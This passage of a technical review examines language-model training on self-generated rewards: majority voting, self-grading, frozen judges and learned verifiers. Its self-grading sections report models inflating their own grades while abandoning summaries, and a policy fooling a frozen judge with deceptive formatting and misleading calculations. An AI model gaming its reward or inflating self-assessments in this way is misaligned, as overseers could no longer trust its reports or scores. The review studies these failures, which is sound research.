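The collapsed model has very low answer entropy but high policy entropy. For example, if it draws each of 20 tokens evenly from 1,000 candidates (6.9 nats per token) and then writes the answer in five tokens, each with probability 1, its answer entropy is 0 but its policy entropy averages 5.5 nats per token. That is about fifteen times the 0.37 nats at which Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts. Shafayat's team saw entropy rise sharply in the collapsing run, but not in a run on the easiest third of DAPO, where the model kept writing sensible responses.

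"Entropy collapse" is a misleading name for this failure because it is the answers that collapse. The average agreement reward measures this directly, since it is the share of samples that match the most common answer.

By contrast, when Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduced Self-Rewarded Training with Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems in *M-GRPO*, they found that policy entropy dropped steeply early in the run. They believe this makes the model confident too soon, and they propose a remedy that slows the drop.

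The two observations are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Early on, the model narrows towards the answers and wordings it already produces most often. Entropy may rise later if the answers stop depending on the questions. Entropy also normally drops early when rewards are based on known answers, as the runs by Cui's team showed. Bai's team compare the entropy curve for voting only with that of their own method, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from voting.

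Accuracy also fell. The table gives the model's reported scores in per cent before training, at the best checkpoint and at the end. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions, and GPQA Diamond is its most carefully checked subset.

| Benchmark | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 47.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 8.8 |
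| GPQA Diamond | 34.4 | 38.3 | 28.5 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.6 | 19.7 | 16.1 |

The final model is worse than the untrained model on MATH500 and not far above guessing on GPQA, but it is better than the untrained model on both AIME sets and on programming. "Collapse" here means a large loss of accuracy, not the total failure that Shafayat's team saw, since a model that answered 1 to every question would not score 47.5% on MATH500. The middle column shows the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Picking that checkpoint requires known answers, so its scores are better than a user of the method could expect. They match the scores of a run with 64 samples per problem, and it is unclear from the paper whether the last column comes from the same run.

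Bai's team also reproduced the failure with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Shafayat's stable runs on MATH-12K, since the problems come from the same dataset. Bai's team used general models and only 8 problems per update, while Shafayat's 7-billion-parameter model was specialized for mathematics. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

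It is also odd that the training reward in Bai's plots crashes along with accuracy, because in the other studies the agreement reward stays high or keeps rising when accuracy falls. The paper refers elsewhere to an "accuracy reward", so the curves may show the true reward, presumably logged for monitoring.

### Votes against known answers, run for run

He et al. trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with DAPO under the default settings described earlier, using votes for the reward in one run and known answers in the other. Early in training, the voting run matched or beat the known-answer run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, its agreement reward kept rising while its test accuracy and reward accuracy both fell.

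Policy entropy fell faster when rewards came from votes than when they came from known answers. One reason may be that more groups produce an update with votes. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct sample. Checking against the known answer gives every sample in these groups a reward of 0, so GRPO makes no update from them. A vote always selects an answer, so every group produces an update unless all eight samples agree, and on average that update favours an answer the model already gave more often.

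He et al. interpret the faster fall in entropy as a sign that reduced uncertainty goes with better performance. That holds early in training, but accuracy later dropped after entropy had fallen, so low entropy does not sustain the gains.

The fall in reward accuracy also doesn't by itself show that the votes got worse. Suppose the vote is right on 60% of problems. On the rest, a wrong answer wins with 30% of the samples, the right answer has 10%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 60%. Those other wrong answers correctly earn no reward, so reward accuracy is $0.6+0.4\times0.6=0.84$. If training then makes every sample match the winning answer to its problem, reward accuracy falls to 0.60 even though no vote has changed. In this example, only a fall below 0.60 would show that votes had gone from right to wrong.

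He's team also track *label accuracy*, the share of problems on which the vote picks the right answer. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately doesn't change it. For the same reason, their threshold for collapse, a reward accuracy below 1%, is stricter than it might seem. Separate sharpening can't bring a run that low unless nearly all the first votes were wrong. If a fair share of them were correct and the run still crosses the threshold, the model must have moved away from right answers it once favoured, as Shafayat's model did when it began to answer 1.

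The default voting run did not get that far in its single pass through the data. He's team then combined the settings that had kept training stable and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes. The team suggest that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is good for this model and dataset but weaker for a general law, because Shafayat's runs on MATH-12K and the old AIME problems ended without a collapse. Those runs were finite, so they don't refute the law either. Shafayat's team say their stable run on the easy DAPO problems could still collapse with more training.

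### How often the vote is wrong

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) reran the TTRL reward in *RESTRAIN* as a baseline for their method. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this reward on about 14,000 English-language problems from DAPO. Accuracy on MATH500 rose at first, then collapsed after 50 steps. The table compares the percentage accuracy of voting with that of GRPO on known answers. MMLU STEM contains multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, while OlympiadBench and Minerva contain mathematics and quantitative-reasoning problems.

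| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 85.0 |
| Minerva | 26.0 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| MMLU STEM | 58.3 | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Average | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.4 |

Training with voting added 4.2 points, less than a third of the 13.4 added by training with known answers. It added almost nothing on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests. The voting scores are all above the starting scores, so they presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

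Voting did better with OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, a base model already trained further on reasoning text. Its average rose from 14.2% to 30.6%, compared with 39.6% after training with known answers. (The paper gives the starting average as 19.2%, but its six starting scores average 14.2%.) Before this training, the model scored 8.6% on MMLU STEM, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, so part of its gain probably came from learning the answer format.

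Yu, Su and colleagues also drew 64 samples per problem from each untrained model. Larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply for small ones. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often still among the 64 samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds that on some prompts the pseudo-label depends heavily on which samples the model draws.

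GRPO gives weak votes more influence than they deserve. When $C$ of $K$ samples give the winning answer, each of them receives an advantage of

$$\hat A=\sqrt{\frac{K-C}{C}}$$

With eight samples, if the winning answer has five votes, each sample that gave it gets an advantage of 0.77. If all eight answers differ, the winner depends on the tie-breaking rule, and its one sample gets 2.65. If the winner has seven votes, each of its samples gets 0.38, for the same total of 2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces an arbitrary answer as strongly, in total, as a near-consensus one. On a difficult dataset such as DAPO, many groups may have no clear winner, which could help explain why voting fails there first.

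### Beyond short mathematical answers

Almost all of these runs trained on mathematics problems with a short final answer, because the method needs a program that can compare answers. He's team note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing them. The programming and science scores in the tables above come from models trained on mathematics, so they measure how well the gains carry over to other subjects. They don't show what would happen if a model trained by voting on programs or essays.

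Voting also assumes that a question has one right answer. *MS-TTRL (2026)* deals with questions that have several. If a prompt asks for any prime between 10 and 20, and the samples split among 11, 13, 17 and 19, the vote rewards one of them and treats the others as mistakes. The model's accuracy would not fall, but it would stop giving the other correct answers. According to *MS-TTRL*, most later versions of TTRL have the same problem because they still rely on how often an answer appears.

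Voting might lead a model to give the same answer to every question sooner when it trains on multiple-choice questions than on open mathematics problems. With four options, every letter starts with substantial support on every question, whereas few answers to open problems are common enough to win votes on many questions. None of the runs in this section with models of 4 billion parameters or more trained on multiple-choice questions.

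The models were all open, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Few training runs were repeated. Yu, Su and colleagues average their scores over 16 "seeds", but these appear to be 16 sampled answers per question from one trained model. Averaging over them reduces the noise in the test scores but does not show how much a second training run would differ from the first.

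## Training runs in which the model grades its own answers

A model whose reward is the grade it writes can raise that reward without improving its answers. This happened within 500 training rounds in a small experiment that tested it directly. Self-grading has mostly gone better when the model being trained could not set the grade directly, either because a frozen copy of the model did the grading or because the judge was trained on human scores.

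### Why the top grade beats honest work

A model that grades itself can always give itself the top grade, which is usually more than it would earn by doing the task honestly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) formalizes this as a lemma. *Wireheading* means raising a reward by interfering with its measurement.

The agent acts in rounds. Its designer cares about an intended reward $R^*$, which depends on the true state of the world, but the agent receives a reward $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on an observation. Task-focused actions affect the observation only by changing the state. The lemma assumes that some other action $a_w$ is available in every state and always has an expected observed reward of 1, and that no task-focused action has an expected observed reward above some bound $r_{\text{task}}<1$.

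The proof is short. If each later round counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, an agent that always chooses $a_w$ earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. An agent that takes a task-focused action now and does as well as possible afterwards earns at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

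To apply this to a language model, Africa and Ting treat the response $y$ and the grade $g$ as one action, with $\tilde R=g$. The pair $(y,1)$ then corresponds to $a_w$ for any $y$, including nonsense.

The lemma nearly restates its assumptions. The grade in one round doesn't affect the next prompt, so the later rounds cancel out, leaving only $1 > r_{\text{task}}$. Gibberish and an excellent answer get the same reward if both are given full marks, so the lemma predicts inflated grades but not worse answers. If a model is always right, as it may be on very easy tasks, honest grading also gets a reward of 1 and the second assumption fails.

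Whether the answers improve depends on the path training takes. Suppose a tabular policy gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, then writes a grade of 1 with probability $q_y$ and a grade of 0 otherwise. The average reward is $\bar q=\sum_y\pi(y)q_y$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \bar q}{\partial(\text{logit of answer }y)}=\pi(y)(q_y-\bar q),\qquad\frac{\partial \bar q}{\partial(\text{logit of grade 1 after }y)}=\pi(y)\,q_y(1-q_y)$$

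Suppose a model produces a right and a wrong answer equally often, and awards full marks to the right one 80% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time. These grades are informative, and the push towards the right answer is 0.05. But the push to raise the grade is 0.08 after the right answer and 0.12 after the wrong one, so the strongest push is towards giving the wrong answer full marks. When the rates reach 99% and 98%, the push towards the right answer falls to 0.0025. Self-grading can therefore improve answers a little at first, while the grades still differ, but the improvement stops as both rates approach 100%.

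### Full marks for poor summaries

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. In each round the model wrote one response, received one reward, and was updated with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so it used about as many samples in total as He's team used for a single update in their default runs.

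The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answers, and its reward is an outside score. In the "Honest" condition, the model also grades its answer, but the reward is still the outside score. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade is the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside rewards. Africa and Ting also report *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the grade was the reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment. Mistral, by contrast, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, which the lemma allows.

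The inflation measured on summaries may partly reflect how accuracy was scored. The score was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A sound one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference, and even with outside rewards the score reached only 0.20. A fair grader who gave such summaries 0.75 would show an inflation of 0.55. Africa and Ting found the same inflation in the "Honest" condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward. They attributed it to overconfidence, which may explain some of it, but a mismatch between the two scales would look the same. On this reading, making the grade the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation, not 0.92.

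The "Honest" condition isn't a neutral baseline either. It doesn't reward accurate grading, but the update still changes how the model grades because it covers the tokens of both the answer and the grade. Whatever grade happened to accompany a good answer becomes more likely.

Inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, which makes it hard to compare between tasks. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, so the low inflation for sentiment is compatible with grades as saturated as those for summaries. This is a problem for the comparison Africa and Ting make when they suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarisation invite more inflation because honest work can be expected to earn less reward on them.

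The fall in summary accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 is harder to dismiss, since both scores were measured with ROUGE. Part of the fall could come from the control condition's simpler prompt, but a score of 0.05 suggests that Llama had largely stopped writing summaries. Africa and Ting say that it mostly abandoned the task.

These results don't show that a model worked out how its reward arises and tampered with it. REINFORCE makes tokens more likely when they precede an above-average reward, and here a high grade is an above-average reward, so a model can learn to give high grades without understanding where its reward comes from. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect reward, for example to influence decisions about their deployment, but their experiment doesn't test this.

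### A frozen copy as the judge

If a frozen model does the grading, the policy no longer controls the grade directly. To be rewarded for a wrong answer, it has to find one that the judge accepts, so whether an action like $a_w$ exists depends on the judge.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used an unchanged copy of the same model as the judge. The judge saw only the text inside designated answer tags and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The first task was Countdown, a puzzle solved by combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, one can reach 19 with $(7\times3)-2$.

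Researchers tried four wordings of the judging prompt and used a formal checker to monitor the results. At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. With three of the prompts, the policy later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, and the self-assigned reward diverged from the true one. With the most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable. That run improved by about 20% over the starting model, as did a run in which the formal checker supplied the reward. Responses lengthened at similar rates in both runs, so the growth in length was not a sign of exploitation.

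The success depended on known answers more than it seems. Simonds's team repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false approvals, and they needed a checker to measure how often those occurred. Someone training on a task without a checker would have had four prompts that all looked good early on and no way to pick the right one.

On a set of simple integration problems, the judge wrongly approved about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the model kept improving. Random errors at fixed rates do little harm. If a share $p$ of answers is right, the average reward is

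$$0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.8\,p$$

which still rises with $p$. Predictable errors are a different matter. If some type of wrong answer gets past the judge every time, it earns 1, while a right answer earns only 0.9 on average. Training then favours the wrong answer, even though the judge's overall error rate may have been low when training began. Simonds's team did see the rate of false approvals creep up during the integration run.

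*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the view that lenient errors are the dangerous kind. Models with 4 billion parameters trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every sample. One over-lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training with the exact checker in every replication, and the loss was statistically significant in most. A lenient checker built differently lowered it further. The flawed checkers are programs, not language models, but comparing their scores with the exact checker's shows how far the training reward differed from the true reward at each step.

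Simonds's team then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 practice integration problems that it wrote itself, with a frozen copy of the model marking its solutions. It scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which the team describe as an 8% improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference equals a fifth of a problem. The model's progress then levelled off, which the team think was probably because the frozen copy never improved as a judge.

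Grading with a stronger model helped in their experiments. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model went from 50% to 67% on the exam, and the judge was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. But that reward is no longer self-generated, and models exploit outside judges too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. It compares policies trained on the verdicts of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of reference judges found that the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the other was still improving at the end. On medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak-judge policy had newly learned to satisfy, and that share rose by about 25 points during training.

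### Countdown again, with a dip and a recovery

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 1,000 more. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it was correct in response to a verification prompt. Both models ended with higher accuracy than in runs that used the average log-probability as the reward.

Reward accuracy dropped at about step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. He's team attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the verifier. The true reward rose throughout, and they conclude that the model was learning to solve the puzzles.

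A reward accuracy above 0.5 is weak support for that conclusion. If a model marks all its answers correct, its reward accuracy equals the share of puzzles it solves, so a model that solves 60% of them reaches 0.6 even though its verdicts carry no information. The steady rise in true reward is better evidence, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same puzzle, and identical verdicts could not have sustained an improvement for long.

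The result also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. Its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending above 80%. He et al. infer that self-verification depends on a model's ability to follow instructions. But an instruction-tuned model also starts with more correct answers, so the answers it approves are correct more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

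He et al. classify this method as an external reward, alongside compilers and formal proof checkers, because checking an answer to Countdown is much easier than finding one. They argue that external rewards avoid the limits of rewards based on confidence or voting, since a compiler doesn't become a worse verifier as the model improves. That argument holds for a compiler, but in the Countdown run the model itself judged the answers, and the program that evaluates the expressions was used only for monitoring. The reward was therefore self-graded, on a task where the model happens to be a good grader.

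How easily an answer can be checked still matters a great deal. A model can verify $(7\times3)-2=19$ by recomputing two operations and comparing the numbers with a list. No comparable procedure exists for a news summary, where Africa and Ting found that the grade stopped reflecting the answer. The two experiments also differ in algorithm, length and prompts, so task type is only the most likely reason for their opposite outcomes.

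### Longer answers and rising scores

Yuan and colleagues trained their self-rewarding models in a few large rounds. In each round, the model scores several of its own answers to every prompt. It then trains on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

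Models acting as judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so answers can lengthen from round to round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, describes this as a "length explosion" and corrects for it when choosing the pairs. If the best and worst scores for a prompt are $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$, every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

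counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The longest answer in a matching band at the bottom becomes the rejected one. With scores from 3.0 to 4.8 and $\rho=0.4$, the upper band starts at 4.08, so a short answer with 4.1 is preferred to a long one with 4.8. Setting $\rho$ to 0 switches the correction off.

The Meta team applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. They compared ordinary self-rewarding with their method, in which the model also judges its own judgements. The table gives average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo that the model won, adjusted for length.

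| Round | Self-rewarding: length | Win rate | Meta-rewarding: length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,943 | 25.5 | 1,943 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 1,983 | 26.9 | 1,949 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 1,940 | 30.4 | 2,001 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 1,967 | 34.9 | 2,064 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 2,005 | 35.5 | 2,003 | 39.4 |
| 4, correction off | 2,063 | 34.7 | 2,212 | – |

With the correction, length barely changed while the win rate rose by 10 and 14 points. Turning the correction off only in the last round made answers about 5% and 7% longer than in round 3. At 7% a round, answers would grow by about a third over four rounds, which is considerable but not explosive. The team reports no lengths for a run that never used the correction.

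Answers can get longer much faster, even when the model doesn't judge them itself. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an outside reward model picked the pairs. Without a length penalty, the average answer length reached 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times that of GPT-4. The raw win rate rose sharply, but the length-adjusted win rate was only 12%.

Judging models have biases besides length. The survey by Pan and colleagues reports that they favour their own text and are swayed by the order in which they see two answers. In the Meta experiment, the order effect grew during training, and so did a more damaging bias towards high scores. When the model compared two of its own judgements of the same answer, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices taught the judge to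 give higher scores.

The team had the judge score a fixed set of answers from the original Llama model. After two rounds of training, the average score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Because the answers had not changed, the rise is evidence that a judge can drift while it trains. The higher scores also left little room at the top of the scale, and the judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers. For the last two rounds, the team trained the model only to answer, not to judge.

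The answers nevertheless improved, as judged by GPT-4, so a drifting grader doesn't ruin training immediately. DPO needs only the ranking of answers to the same prompt, and a judge that adds half a point to every score doesn't change the ranking until scores start to reach the maximum. Problems may also take more than a few rounds to appear. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a baseline that starts from a Llama-3 model and uses a language model to judge the answers. The baseline's length-adjusted win rate went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then to 16.9% over three rounds. According to the paper, self-rewarding had so far brought gains for at most three rounds, though the Meta team's runs, from the following month, improved for four.

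Results at a larger scale are more encouraging. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), models of up to 72 billion parameters judged individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. They still judged well over the rounds without new training data for judging. Their solutions came to have fewer but longer steps.

Little theory applies to training runs in which the model grades its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but the "judge" in its training loop is the log-probability of the response under the current policy, so the guarantees concern a confidence reward, not written grades. Total log-probability favours short responses, whereas written grades tend to favour long ones.

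### Mathematical proofs at full scale

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest case, a model built on DeepSeek-V3.2 that writes mathematical proofs and grades them. The proofs are in ordinary prose, so the formal proof checkers that some methods use to confirm votes can't check them. Before any special training, when the model wrote a proof and an assessment in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even where a trained verifier easily found flaws.

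The team therefore started with the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis and a score, with a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for writing $s'$ where the expert had given $s$. But a verifier could earn this reward by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws. Experts then scored the analyses too, and the team used their scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the flaws described in an analysis exist. Its verdict became a further factor in the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

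The proof writer came next. It produces a proof and a grade $s'$ for that proof, and the verifier's score $s$ determines the value of both:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

$m$ is the meta-verification score for the writer's own analysis. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The last column of the table gives the maximum reward, reached when $m=1$.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own grade | Reward if the grade were the reward | Reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 |
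|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The writer gets no reward for grading a failed proof as a success and 0.24 for grading it as a failure. Africa and Ting's lemma no longer applies, because the writer gets the top reward for giving itself the top grade only when the verifier agrees. The writer could still increase its reward by fooling the verifier, the weakness Simonds's team found in their frozen judge.

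*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle on a small scale, rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model both for answering well and for predicting the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers. Even before training, the model's predictions were well above chance, though noisy and often overconfident. After training on 160 different examples, the average error fell by between 0.25 and 0.66 points on a ten-point scale, and the answers did not get worse. A model's grades thus contain information that training can sharpen, provided it rewards accurate grades rather than high ones.

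The proof writer's reward depends entirely on the verifier, which was trained using expert scores in the early iterations. Both terms of the formula were therefore based indirectly on human scores, though no person graded the proofs as the writer trained. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced the expert scores. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. The label was the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses agreed on, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. The paper doesn't give the number of proofs that experts scored, so the human share can't be calculated.

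Repeated analysis helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If it catches an error 5% of the time, eight independent attempts all miss it 66% of the time, and 64 attempts all miss it 4% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises an error, the proof gets the label 1 however many attempts it makes, and the next verifier learns that such proofs are correct. Two iterations may be too few for these lenient mistakes to build up. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks.

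Mathematicians also assessed the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results came from a long search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds. The verifier must have tracked correctness fairly well to guide that search. But Shao's team didn't train a version without expert scores, so we can't tell from their results how well self-grading would have worked by itself.

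## What measurements inside the failing models show

When a model is rewarded based on its own confidence, training mostly raises the model's confidence in the outputs it already favored, whether or not they are correct. Researchers who tracked such runs problem by problem, or counted the words in the responses, also found that much of the early gain comes from better formatting. Only some of this evidence comes from experiments that deliberately changed a run. The rest is correlational, so it can't show whether one quantity caused another to change.

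### Four ways a single problem can go

The 25 single-problem runs by He and colleagues show this sharpening in the most detail. Each run used the average log-probability as the reward. The team tracked whether the greedy answer was correct and whether the sample with the highest reward was correct, since training reinforces that sample most strongly. They found four patterns.

| Greedy answer at the start | Highest-reward sample during training | Greedy answer at the end |
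|---|---|---|
| Right | Right throughout | Right, with more confidence |
| Wrong | Wrong almost throughout | Wrong, with more confidence |
| Wrong | Usually right | Right |
| Right | Alternates between right and wrong | Wrong |

The first two rows together cover 22 problems, the third covers two, and the last covers one. Confidence also rose on the three problems where the answer changed.

Training with a reward for confidence can change a model's greedy answer because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely response. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most likely second token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.24, but the best response starting with B has probability 0.36. Their average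 log-probabilities are −0.71 and −0.51, so the response starting with B gets the higher reward. If that response is correct, training replaces a wrong greedy answer with a right one. Training has still only strengthened a preference the model already had, but the preference was for a whole response instead of the next token.

Training was the only thing changing these models, so it caused the rise in confidence. The link between the highest-reward sample and the final answer is weaker evidence of causation, because it rests on three changed answers and the team observed that sample during the same run. A model that is learning to answer correctly draws more correct samples, so its top sample will be right more often whatever caused the change. Checking the top sample before the first update would show whether it drove the change or only reflected it.

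### Training on errors can help elsewhere

Training that reinforces a wrong answer to one problem can correct the answer to another. When He's team trained a model on six problems for which its most confident sample was usually wrong, the training corrected its answers to the two problems in the third row of the table. The team concluded that sharpening helps on an unseen problem if the model is more confident in correct answers to that problem than in wrong ones.

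However, this design could detect improvement but not damage, because the model initially got both test problems wrong and the team tracked none that it initially got right.

A larger test avoids some of these limits. He and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem in the DAPO set and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. They trained the model on those problems using votes among eight samples. A few early votes picked the right answer, but none did after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Those benchmarks include problems that the model could already solve, so damage to the model would have lowered its scores.

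This shows that a small training set can produce gains even if nearly every reward is wrong, but the team ran no comparison with random rewards, so the votes may not have caused the gains. In the code experiments by Jin and colleagues, a random reward did about as well as rewards for confidence. Voting may also have taught the model to finish its answers in a readable form, since a response without a final answer can't win a vote.

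### Better format, then fewer right answers

Zhang and colleagues traced Qwen2.5-3B's early gain on MATH500 to answer format. The table gives the full counts behind that gain, with the corrected total for update 40. Each row adds up to 495 or 496 of the 500 questions.

| Update | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, correct format | Wrong, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
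| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

The gain in the first 20 updates came entirely from format. By update 40, the number of answers that earned credit was back to 261, almost exactly where it started. The model had learned the format but lost 30 right answers, and a plot of accuracy would not show these two changes separately.

These counts break down the gain in one run, so they show clearly where it came from. They don't explain why right answers then disappeared, and they cover only one model. Models that write longer responses may gain in a different way.

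### Fewer second thoughts

Zhang's team attribute the later losses to a shortage of *transitional words*, which mark a turn or a new assumption in the reasoning. They counted 14 of them: but, however, wait, suppose, assume, if, let, check, unless, perhaps, maybe, might, alternatively and recall. A model's prediction of what comes next is often uncertain at these words, so a reward for certainty discourages them. On this account, using fewer of them helps at first because the model no longer keeps rechecking a finished answer until it hits the length limit, but further reductions remove checks that would have caught mistakes.

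The table shows how often these words appeared in MATH500 responses during training with the self-certainty reward.

| Updates | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

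Transitional words became rarer in every model, but only Qwen3-1.7B fits the explanation well. In Qwen3-4B, their frequency stopped falling after 20 updates, yet accuracy on MATH500 dropped by another five points in the next 20. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency had fallen by almost half by update 20, when accuracy peaked. Over the next 60 updates, the frequency barely changed while accuracy fell by 13 points. The word list also includes "let" and "if", which in mathematics often introduce a definition rather than express doubt.

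One of the paper's examples illustrates the mechanism with a question about the remainder when a polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, $-13x+3$, and confirmed it by substituting 1 and −1, but ran out of tokens before finishing. After 80 updates with token-level entropy as the reward, the model added up the terms in $x$ incorrectly and answered $-5x+3$. Substituting 1 would have revealed the error, since the polynomial equals −10 there and the model's answer equals −2. But after 40 updates the model had solved the problem without a separate check, so the missing check left the error uncorrected but didn't cause it.

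This evidence is correlational, because Zhang's team did not test whether putting the words back, or removing them from an untrained model, changed accuracy. Their table also leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that kept improving, so we can't tell whether it lost these words too.

Jin and colleagues report a similar decline in "thinking and reasoning tokens" on programming problems. Under confidence rewards, their measure fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 by step 100, compared with 11.4 under verified rewards. The paper calls this measure a density in one place and a count in another, which matters because the responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000. If it is a count, these tokens rose from fewer than two per thousand to between four and seven per thousand, so the model would have cut other text faster than its reasoning words.

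### Confidence in right and wrong programs

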